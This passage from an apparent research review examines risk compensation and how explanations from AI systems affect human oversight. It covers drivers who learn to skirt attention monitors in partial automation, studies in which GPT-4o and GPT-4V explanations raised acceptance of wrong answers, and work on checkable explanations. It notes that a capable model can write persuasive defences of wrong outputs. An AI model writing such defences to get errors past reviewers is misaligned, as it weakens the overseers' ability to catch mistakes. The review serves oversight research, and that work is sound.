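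Wilde's defenders can reply that people's target level of risk has fallen, but nobody can check this without a way to measure the target. Evans compares the debate to one about whether the earth is flat, though he allows that a belted driver on a modern motorway might feel about as safe as someone on a country road in 1920. A constant feeling of risk would not stop safety measures from saving lives. The evidence is against Wilde's stronger claim that accident rates return to a fixed level.

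### Helmets, HIV prevention and face masks

Outside driving, the evidence for compensation depends heavily on what researchers measure. In one experiment, adult cyclists who usually wore helmets rode more slowly without one, but those who usually didn't rode at the same speed either way. So taking away protection people are used to may make them more careful, even if giving it to new users does not make them reckless. A Spanish study of cycling accidents from 1990 to 1999 found no strong evidence that helmet wearers compensated, but could not rule it out.

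Drivers may also respond to a cyclist's helmet. In England, Ian Walker recorded about 2,500 vehicles overtaking a cyclist and found that drivers passed 8.5 centimetres closer when the cyclist wore a helmet. Jake Olivier reanalysed the data and argued that this made no real difference to safety, since drivers typically left more than a metre. Walker disagreed, and their dispute was partly about whether a small change in behaviour matters when nobody has shown that it causes injuries.

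The mask study described earlier has the same gap between behaviour and harm. People kept less distance from each other when a mask was involved, but that alone does not show that more of them became infected.

In HIV prevention, the results are mixed. Male circumcision lowers the chance of infection, but across 15 studies, circumcised men who had sex with men were no more likely than uncircumcised men to skip condoms or have several partners. Edward Green, a researcher at Harvard, has argued that compensation explains why condom programmes failed to reduce HIV in some countries, but this is weaker evidence because many other things affect a country's infection rate. Placebo-controlled trials can show that a preventive drug works, but not how people behave once they know they are taking it. Participants do not know whether they have the real drug, so both groups have the same reason to take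 risks.

### Drivers who watch a machine drive

Partial driving automation is the closest case to overseeing an AI system. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system fails. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, regards these systems as a convenience rather than a safety feature. Drivers who look away may therefore do so because they feel safer, are bored or want to use the time. This makes studies of these drivers better evidence about vigilance than about risk compensation in the strict sense.

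In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvos to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Analysts watched video of motorway driving and recorded when drivers were doing something else with their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The researchers split the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study.

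| Group | Weeks | Time distracted, driving manually | Time distracted, with Pilot Assist | Hours recorded with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B paid more attention with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction with the system more than tripled in the second fortnight. A test that ended after two weeks would have suggested that automation made these drivers more vigilant. But the later figures are based on very little driving. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes shared among ten people, and the rise in group A was not statistically significant.

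Group C provides most of the data, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They did more motorway driving and had the newest software. Their training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the other groups heard mostly about its limits. Any of these differences could explain why they relaxed sooner. They also became more distracted when driving manually, which suggests that some of the change was unrelated to automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* notes that its own results might likewise show drivers growing comfortable with multitasking in an unfamiliar car.

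An earlier IIHS article, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), provides less independent confirmation than it appears to. It covers ten Volvo drivers whose data became group A, and IIHS corrected the results after finding errors in how analysts coded the video.

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) provide better support in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, an analysis of two studies of everyday driving. 13News Now reported that experienced users were nearly twice as likely to drive distracted with the assistance systems on as with them off, while less experienced users were less likely to drive distracted with them on. That matches groups A and B. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues found that drivers spent more time on other tasks when partial automation was active than when it was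 available but off. But drivers choose when to switch it on, and they may do so on easy stretches of road where they would have been less attentive anyway.

#### Reminders to pay attention

Carmakers try to prevent this by checking that drivers are still engaged. Another study from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. When the steering wheel did not detect the driver's hands, the car displayed a reminder, then gave stronger warnings if the driver did not respond. Eventually, the car could stop and lock the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

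According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), reminders per mile for Tesla drivers rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Escalations fell because drivers had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel. Tesla could have mistaken this for greater attentiveness by looking only at escalations. Around the time of each reminder, drivers looked away more and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. About half of the reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, so the sensor was also a poor measure of attention. Similarly, if a company requires a code reviewer to click a button confirming that she has read each change, she could learn to click without reading carefully, and the clicks could be a poor measure of her attention.

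The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found a similar weakness after two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise. Ford used a camera to check where drivers were looking, but a brief glance at the road reset the system's timer. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a driver in San Antonio was looking repeatedly at the car's display when he hit a stationary vehicle at nearly 75 miles per hour. Investigators blamed overreliance on the automation in both crashes, though the driver in the other crash, in Philadelphia, was also impaired and speeding. The crashes show that lost vigilance can be fatal, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

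#### Crashes

If automation made drivers much less safe overall, the effect might appear in crash records. IIHS (2024) compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation and found no clear benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. Nissans with the full system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 49% fewer for cars that had only collision warnings and emergency braking. But this difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers had little reason to switch the system on. It was also greatest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

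The records cannot establish that distraction cancels the whole benefit of automated steering, because they do not show whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and nobody knows how many crashes it would have prevented with fully attentive drivers. They also give no sign of a large increase in crashes. Drivers may look away mostly when little is happening, or the car may make up for much of their inattention.

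### How large offsets are, and when

Across road safety research, compensation generally offsets less than half of a measure's direct benefit. Evans's comparisons fit what Hedlund and Elvik expected. Offsets were larger for noticeable measures that prevent crashes, and there was little sign of any for measures that only make a crash less deadly. He put the offset for seat belts between 10% and *minus* 20%. A negative offset would mean that belts might make drivers slightly more careful, perhaps because fastening one reminds them that crashes happen. He knew of no case in which people measurably compensated for a change they could not see.

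Offsets above 100% are rarer, but two of Evans's examples resemble what an interpretability tool might do. In an American study, pedestrians were about twice as likely to be hit on painted crossings as on unpainted ones, after allowing for how many people used each. The paint seems to have made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. In Israel, engineers made green lights blink for their last two or three seconds to warn drivers of the change, and crashes increased. Evans suspects that drivers used the warning to get through before the light turned red. A tool that only reassures or informs people has no direct protective benefit to offset any carelessness it causes.

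Most of this research is about people protecting their own bodies while they drive, cycle or have sex. Only the studies of partial automation concern people whose job is to watch a machine and step in when it fails. The most detailed of these recorded about 31 hours of driving with the automation on. The drivers in that study also watched the machine directly, without information from a second system about why it steered as it did.

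## Do explanations make people accept more wrong AI outputs?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Many researchers had hoped that people who saw an AI's reasons would notice bad ones and reject the answer. Earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained itself, but in those experiments the AI alone was more accurate than either the person or the two together. People could do better just by copying it, so the improvement did not show that explanations helped them judge its answers. Bansal and colleagues used AI systems about as accurate as their participants, so that copying would bring little gain. The AI's help still improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

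Three more recent experiments tested fluent prose explanations written by language models. Two involved medical decisions with known right answers, and the third a competition where the right answer was a matter of judgement.

### Medical students choosing a drug

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 exam questions each (3,855 decisions). Each question described a patient and listed five drugs, one of them correct. The student divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded honest and accurate answers. The researchers did not plant any errors. GPT-4o had answered 73.4% of the test bank questions correctly, while the students averaged 61.7% on a warm-up set.

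The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four kinds of advice. About half saw a single recommended drug, and the rest saw GPT-4o's top two choices with percentages, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate. Some students in each half also received a written explanation. The table shows the average final weight students gave the correct drug, which the researchers call accuracy.

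| | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| GPT-4o wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Most of the harm came from the wrong advice itself. When GPT-4o was wrong, students who saw no explanation gave the correct drug less than 20% of their points, the share it would have received from an even split. Explanations lowered that share further, especially for students who had first chosen the correct drug. Those students left 35.7% of their points on it without an explanation and 21.3% with one. But explanations helped most when students began with the wrong drug and received correct advice, raising their accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%.

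These figures don't directly measure overreliance. The closest measure is how far students changed the weight they gave the drug GPT-4o recommended. When GPT-4o was wrong, the average change was 48 points without an explanation and 56 with one. When it was right, the changes were smaller, at 35 and 37 points, probably because many students had already favoured the same drug.

#### Measuring trust through beliefs

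Khanna and colleagues measured trust indirectly in two ways. For one measure, they asked students, before showing them the AI's advice, to predict how concentrated their points would be after seeing it. Concentration runs from 0.2, for equal points on all five drugs, to 1, for all the points on one. The trust score is the increase a student expects divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a student who starts at 0.2 and expects to reach 0.68 expects an increase of 0.48 out of a possible 0.8, which gives a score of 0.6. On questions GPT-4o answered correctly, students in the explanation groups averaged 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the others. On questions it got wrong, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

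The other measure works backwards from how much a student changed her mind. Let *p* be the weight she gave the recommended drug before the advice and *π* the weight she gave it afterwards. If the AI's errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, the accuracy that would justify her change is

implied accuracy = *π*(1 − *p*)/4 ÷ [*p*(1 − *π*) + *π*(1 − *p*)/4].

Suppose she gives a drug a 30% chance of being the right choice, and GPT-4o then recommends it. If she thinks GPT-4o is right 73% of the time, she should raise that chance to 82%. If she raises it to 93%, she is treating GPT-4o as about 89% accurate.

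Without explanations, students acted as if GPT-4o were 83.9% accurate on the questions it got right and 75.8% accurate on those it got wrong. With explanations, these figures rose to 88.2% and 79.2%. Averaged over all questions, explanations raised the implied accuracy from about 82% to 86%. Students relied on GPT-4o too heavily even without explanations, though some of this overreliance may have been reasonable, because they were told only that the AI was more than 70% accurate.

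Khanna and colleagues explain the results with a model in which a convincing explanation multiplies the odds a reader gives to the AI's answer being right. They assume that GPT-4o's explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, so the multiplier is the same for both. Explanations then help readers on the 73% of questions where GPT-4o is right and hurt them on the rest. Explanations raised students' confidence even when the advice was wrong, which fits this model.

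#### Why percentages did not prevent the harm

Explanations did more harm when GPT-4o gave percentages than when it didn't. The researchers had expected the opposite, because students would see from the percentages that its answers were uncertain. The table shows students' accuracy when GPT-4o was wrong.

| Form of advice | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 10.4% | 7.3% | −3.1 points |
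| Two drugs with percentages | 18.2% | 11.6% | −6.6 points |

Percentages protected students who saw no explanation, but explanations removed much of that protection. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a figure such as 70% leaves a student in doubt, and that reading a coherent argument then persuades the student to favour the AI's answer. In their example, the explanation acknowledges that fenofibrate works particularly well for very high triglycerides but gives reasons to start with statins, so a student who might have split her points has a reason not to. GPT-4o's second choice may also have sometimes been correct, and students may have given it some weight until they read the case against it.

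However, students who saw percentages with an explanation were still more accurate than those who saw one drug with an explanation. Explanations therefore did more harm alongside percentages only because the percentages had created more caution for them to remove. The evidence for this larger harm is also weak. The 3.1-point drop could be due to chance, and the difference between the two formats in how explanations affected implied accuracy passed only a lenient statistical test.

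### The break-even cost

Since GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, the net effect of explanations on accuracy was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points.

This calculation treats every point of accuracy as equally valuable. If a point lost by following wrong advice costs more than about 3.5 times what a point gained from right advice is worth (4.6 divided by 1.3), explanations do net harm. More generally,

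break-even cost ratio = (share of advice that is right × gain) ÷ (share that is wrong × loss).

The break-even ratio of 3.5 is imprecise. The margin of error on the 4.9-point loss runs from 1.8 to 8.0 points, so even if the gain is exactly 6.3 points, the true ratio could be as high as 9 or as low as 2. The ratio also varies between groups of students.

| Group | Gain when GPT-4o was right | Loss when it was wrong | Net effect | Break-even ratio |
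|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 6.3 | 4.9 | +3.3 | 3.5 |
| Saw one drug | 6.6 | 3.1 | +4.0 | 5.8 |
| Saw percentages | 6.0 | 6.6 | +2.6 | 2.5 |
| Less accurate, more confident | 14.9 | 3.7 | +9.9 | 10.9 |
| More accurate, less confident | 3.6 | 12.4 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

The last two rows come from an exploratory analysis that divided students by the accuracy and confidence of their first answers. Explanations helped most when a student was confidently wrong. They slightly lowered the overall accuracy of students who knew more than most but were less confident, although a loss this small could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for oversight, because a company would probably want reviewers who are knowledgeable and slow to feel certain.

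For the patients in these questions, a student wrongly following GPT-4o is probably not 3.5 times as harmful as a student wrongly ignoring it, since both mistakes lead to the wrong drug. In code review, approving a security hole can easily be that much worse than rejecting a sound change. The same explanations could therefore be worth having in a clinic but harmful in code review, even if they had the same effect on accuracy in both.

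### Lay people and physicians judging skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation and tested people with very different levels of training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives rounded versions of the study's main figures for lay people.

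In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged each photograph with and without help from an AI, which was wrong on two of the 12. The AI always gave an answer and a confidence level. Some participants also saw a heat map of the areas that most influenced the answer, some saw similar images with the same label, and others read an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. The table shows how accuracy changed from participants' unaided level, in percentage points.

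| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Both the gain when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong increase with each row. This is what would happen if explanations made people more willing to follow the AI without helping them tell good answers from bad. As with the medical students, the advice alone caused most of the harm. The written explanation accounts for 6.5 of the 21.1 points lost, a statistically significant addition.

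Compared with the answer alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points on the ten images the AI got right and lowered it by 6.5 points on the two it got wrong. The explanations therefore did net harm only if an error on the images the AI got wrong was more than 3.7 times as harmful as an error on the others (10 × 4.8 divided by 2 × 6.5). That ratio is very close to the one for the medical students. A missed melanoma could easily be more than 3.7 times as harmful as a false alarm, but the AI made both kinds of mistake, so this is not enough to show net harm.

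In one of the false alarms, the AI classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so a lay reader had little reason to object. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented features, but more often treated partial or unclear ones as though they met the criteria for the diagnosis. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then argued for whichever answer it received. Its explanation could therefore describe the mole accurately but reveal nothing about why the classifier made its decision. The instructions to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone.

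*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. That is surprising if people are weighing the argument, and it doesn't show whether the non-experts were persuaded or had merely stopped checking.

#### Did the physicians resist?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. This is much harder than choosing between two labels. The AI's advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points overall. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians checked the advice against their own knowledge and resisted the errors.

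This conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. If they did about as well on the images the AI got wrong, following all of its wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy on those images by at most about 11.5 percentage points. Their accuracy also doesn't show how often they followed the AI. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have been overreliant, but her accuracy would have stayed the same.

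Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more. Experience may explain the difference, but so may the way the researchers measured deference. They counted people as deferential if they were right only on images the AI got right. Someone who knows little dermatology will tend to fit this description even if she ignores the AI, because she will probably get the other images wrong. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

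The physicians' resistance also seemed to depend on whether they made their own diagnosis first. When they saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making a diagnosis, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first. Each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so this is a difference of three or four people. It still deserves attention because code reviewers usually see the AI's output first too.

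Physicians gained less from written explanations than from the AI's answer alone (17.7 points compared with 25.8), but the difference could be due to chance. In the eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, however, 76 dermatologists scored higher with explanations (82.7%) than with the AI's predictions alone (79.9%). Explanations improved the scores of 34 dermatologists and lowered those of 20. The scores combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the dermatologists may have caught more of its errors, or may just have followed it more often when it was right.

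### Screening proposals for a competition

The third experiment is closer to ordinary office work. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They asked 228 people to screen 48 real proposals from a health equity competition. The screeners made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should go forward, with a timer counting down two and a half minutes for each. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation, or with its recommendation and written reasons.

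The researchers treated three of MIT Solve's five criteria, such as whether a prototype exists, as objective. The other two, such as whether a proposal is good enough to deserve a reviewer's time, depend more on opinion. The table, based on figures from Lane and colleagues, shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
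| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejecting | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

Here again, the recommendation had a much larger effect than the reasons. The reasons mattered mainly when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on a subjective criterion, where they raised agreement by 12 points. They made no significant difference on the objective criteria, perhaps because screeners can check those themselves, for example by looking for a prototype in the application.

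In this experiment, the written reasons made screeners more willing to accept an objection, but not more likely to accept a recommendation to pass. This matters for oversight because the greatest danger is usually a tool that wrongly reports no problem. Turning down a good proposal does some harm, but a code reviewer who defers too readily to a tool's warnings is making the safer kind of mistake.

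#### Did explained advice improve decisions?

Accounts of this experiment differ on whether GPT-4's advice was still useful when it came with reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference version, reports that the advice led to better decisions than screening without AI, with or without reasons. Adding reasons made people follow the advice more but did not improve their decisions further.

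A later version is less favourable to explanations. The researchers now conclude that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons, according to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Screeners who saw reasons rejected substantially more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that the panel had four members and that the reasons also reduced the number of weak proposals that got through.

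Both accounts describe the same experiment, so the difference between them must come from the analysis or from the standard used to judge decisions. That standard is open to dispute because it treated the experts' preferences as the right answers. GPT-4 recommended rejecting only 28 proposals, so any finding about its wrong rejections depends on fewer than 28 cases. Both accounts report that adding reasons made people follow GPT-4 more but didn't improve their decisions compared with showing the recommendation alone.

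Only 72 of the 228 participants were experts, meaning staff, judges or others connected with MIT Solve. The other 156 were mostly students, so it is misleading to call the participants experienced evaluators, as Wright and Okoone both do. In the 2024 version, the effects were similar for both groups.

### Does expertise protect people?

The medical students, lay participants and proposal screeners all followed the AI more when it gave written reasons, at least for some kinds of advice. The results for expertise are less consistent. Xu and colleagues found that physicians resisted the AI's errors, Khanna and colleagues found that wrong explanations did the most damage to students who had been right at first, and Lane and colleagues found little difference between experts and non-experts.

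Some of this disagreement probably arises because the groups differed in how often they would have been right without the AI. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only when a person would otherwise have answered correctly. More knowledgeable students would have done so more often than less knowledgeable ones, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy more. The physicians' images were so hard that few physicians would have answered correctly on their own. A better test of expertise would use cases that experts usually get right without help, give them wrong advice with and without an explanation, and count how often they switch to the AI's answer.

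Explanations may also mislead AI systems that oversee other AI. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality Without Usefulness* that well-written explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In a test on data unlike what the predicting model was built for, explanations made a language model judge worse at flagging unreliable predictions.

### What happens when errors are rare

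The two medical experiments largely avoid a criticism sometimes made of overreliance experiments, that their AI systems fail unrealistically often. The 27% error rate was GPT-4o's actual rate, and the one-in-six error rate for the lay participants was close to the skin classifier's real performance. But all three experiments used versions of GPT-4 from 2023 or 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these. Many overseers now check systems that make serious errors much less often.

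If explanations always added 6.3 points when the AI was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong, they would become more worthwhile as the AI improved. At 73% accuracy, they would help overall as long as accepting a wrong answer was less than 3.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That limit would rise to about 12 times at 90% accuracy and 127 times at 99%. But the gain would probably shrink, because people already accept most of what a highly accurate AI tells them, so an explanation can't do much to increase their acceptance of right answers. If the gain fell to 1 point and the loss stayed at 4.9, the limit at 99% accuracy would be about 20 times. For an overseer whose job is to stop rare but very serious failures, the actual ratio could easily be higher than that.

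The loss could be larger or smaller when AI errors are rare. Participants in these experiments saw a wrong answer every few questions, which gave them a reason to stay alert. An overseer who sees one serious error in a thousand outputs doesn't get those frequent reminders. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon suggesting that human overseers become harder and more expensive to motivate as AI becomes more reliable. If overseers of a reliable system already approve nearly everything, a persuasive explanation can't make them much less vigilant. If they still catch a fair share of the rare errors, it could do more damage than in these experiments, because a more capable model can also write a more convincing defence of a wrong answer.

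## When do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations can help people catch an AI system's mistakes when checking the explanation takes much less effort than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. The paper argues that people who accept wrong answers have often decided, perhaps without noticing, that checking isn't worth the effort.

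### Making the check cheaper

In this account, someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it or do the task herself. Accepting it takes no effort but leaves her exposed to the AI's mistakes. Checking it or doing the task herself reduces that risk but takes time and concentration. She weighs the effort against the risk and picks the option that seems best. An explanation changes her choice only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

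A simple version of the rule is that she checks when

chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching an error > cost of the cheapest check.

Suppose a code reviewer thinks that one in five of an agent's changes is faulty, and that catching a fault is worth 30 minutes of her time. She will check a change only if checking takes less than six minutes. A typical change takes her 20 minutes to work through, so she approves it unchecked. A written explanation that cuts this to 15 minutes makes no difference. But if a tool points to an input that might crash the program, and she can try it in two minutes, she will. If a change is simple enough to read in three minutes, she will check it without either tool.

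The same rule shows why rare errors are a problem. If only one change in a hundred were faulty, she would spend at most 18 seconds checking each change, so even the two-minute test would not seem worth running.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to vary the effort required. Each maze had four possible exits, one of which was correct. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. As an explanation, some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

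In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of three sizes. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small ones, which people could easily solve themselves. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one.

The second experiment replaced the highlighted route with a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list described the same route but took much more effort to follow. People who saw the list accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlights, and about as many as people who saw no explanation.

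The researchers then tried to make mistakes impossible to miss by coloring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, which is encouraging, but each of them saw only about three wrong answers. The blue line also depends on software that can already detect where the AI broke the rules. If a company had such software for its code, it could reject faulty changes automatically, without a reviewer.

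Larger bonuses for correct answers also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning less for solving it with an explanation too. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to estimate how much each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up more for explanations that saved them more effort. On average, they gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions.

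A highlighted route through a maze is an unusually good explanation because it contains everything needed to check the answer. If the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. The nearest equivalents in software are a proof that a computer can check and a test that reproduces a bug. A heat map on a photograph of a mole, by contrast, shows which areas influenced the AI but not whether they are signs of cancer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that such highlights are incomplete, and they did not test flawed explanations.

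They also use their account to interpret the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance. Judging whether a text was positive or negative may have been so easy that an explanation saved little effort, while the explanations for law school entrance questions may have been too hard to follow. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known.

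### Sources and contradictions

A language model's answers rarely come with anything as easy to check as a route through a maze. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked for features of ordinary chatbot answers that might help people notice errors. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. The participants paid attention to explanations, links to sources and places where ChatGPT contradicted itself.

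The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

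| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as they did for the medical students. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what an overseer would want. But when people saw an explanation as well as sources, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

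The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24% if they had links but didn't open any. Some of this difference may be because people who already doubted the answer had more reason to click.

The sources were also better than an overseer can count on. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. Even when they asked Perplexity to justify a wrong answer, the pages it linked to were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader could find the facts that contradicted Theta. A system that cited only pages supporting its mistake would give readers much less protection against error.

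People were also less likely to accept Theta's wrong answers when its explanations contradicted themselves, agreeing 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent. For example, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader needs only rough arithmetic to see that this is about half. This fits the cost-benefit account, because the explanation made the answer very easy to check.

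The evidence on contradictions is weaker than the evidence on sources. The researchers found contradictions in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers but did not add or remove any, so people may have had other reasons to doubt those three. Newer models may also contradict themselves less often or less obviously, which would remove a useful warning while some answers were still wrong.

### Arguments for and against

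Another way to expose the flaws in an answer is to ask a model to argue against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared this with explanations that only defend the answer. They showed high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves.

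Each participant judged whether eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, were correct, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw the answers alone. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning traces, summaries of the traces, explanations defending the answers, and arguments for and against each answer. A second DeepSeek model wrote the explanations and arguments after R1 had answered.

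Because half the answers were wrong, overreliance follows from two figures that Palod and colleagues report for each group. With *a* again as the share of right answers accepted, which the researchers call recall, and *b* as the share of wrong ones,

accuracy = ½ × *a* + ½ × (1 − *b*), so *b* = 1 − 2 × accuracy + *a*.

For the group that saw only the answer, accuracy was 53.8% and *a* was 60.9%, so *b* was 1 − 1.076 + 0.609, or about 53%.

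| Shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues also directly report the share of wrong answers accepted. Those figures differ from the derived ones by about a percentage point, perhaps because of missing responses.

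Reasoning traces and one-sided explanations led people to accept more answers, and most of the extra acceptance was of right answers. Compared with the answer alone, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2, and the directly reported figures show no increase for wrong answers. The researchers conclude that both are "persuasive but not informative", but their results are less damning than that. If people had learned nothing from the traces about which answers to accept, the increases for right and wrong answers should have been closer together.

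The researchers' main measure, "false trust" (the share of accepted answers that were wrong), leads to the same conclusion. It was 47% for people who saw only the answer and between 41% and 44% for the other groups. For a company that wants to know how many wrong answers its reviewers would let through, *b* is the better measure, because a group can lower its false trust just by accepting more right answers.

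People shown arguments for and against accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the best result of any group. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers in total, so a difference of six or seven points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The gains on right answers from traces and one-sided explanations are less likely to be due to chance, though those groups were also small.

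#### When a trace looks wrong

Participants' ratings suggest how the traces might have helped. They rated one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, although a different model had written them afterwards. They rated the actual traces helpful only 57% of the time. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 36% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were more often correct when they found the trace unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%).

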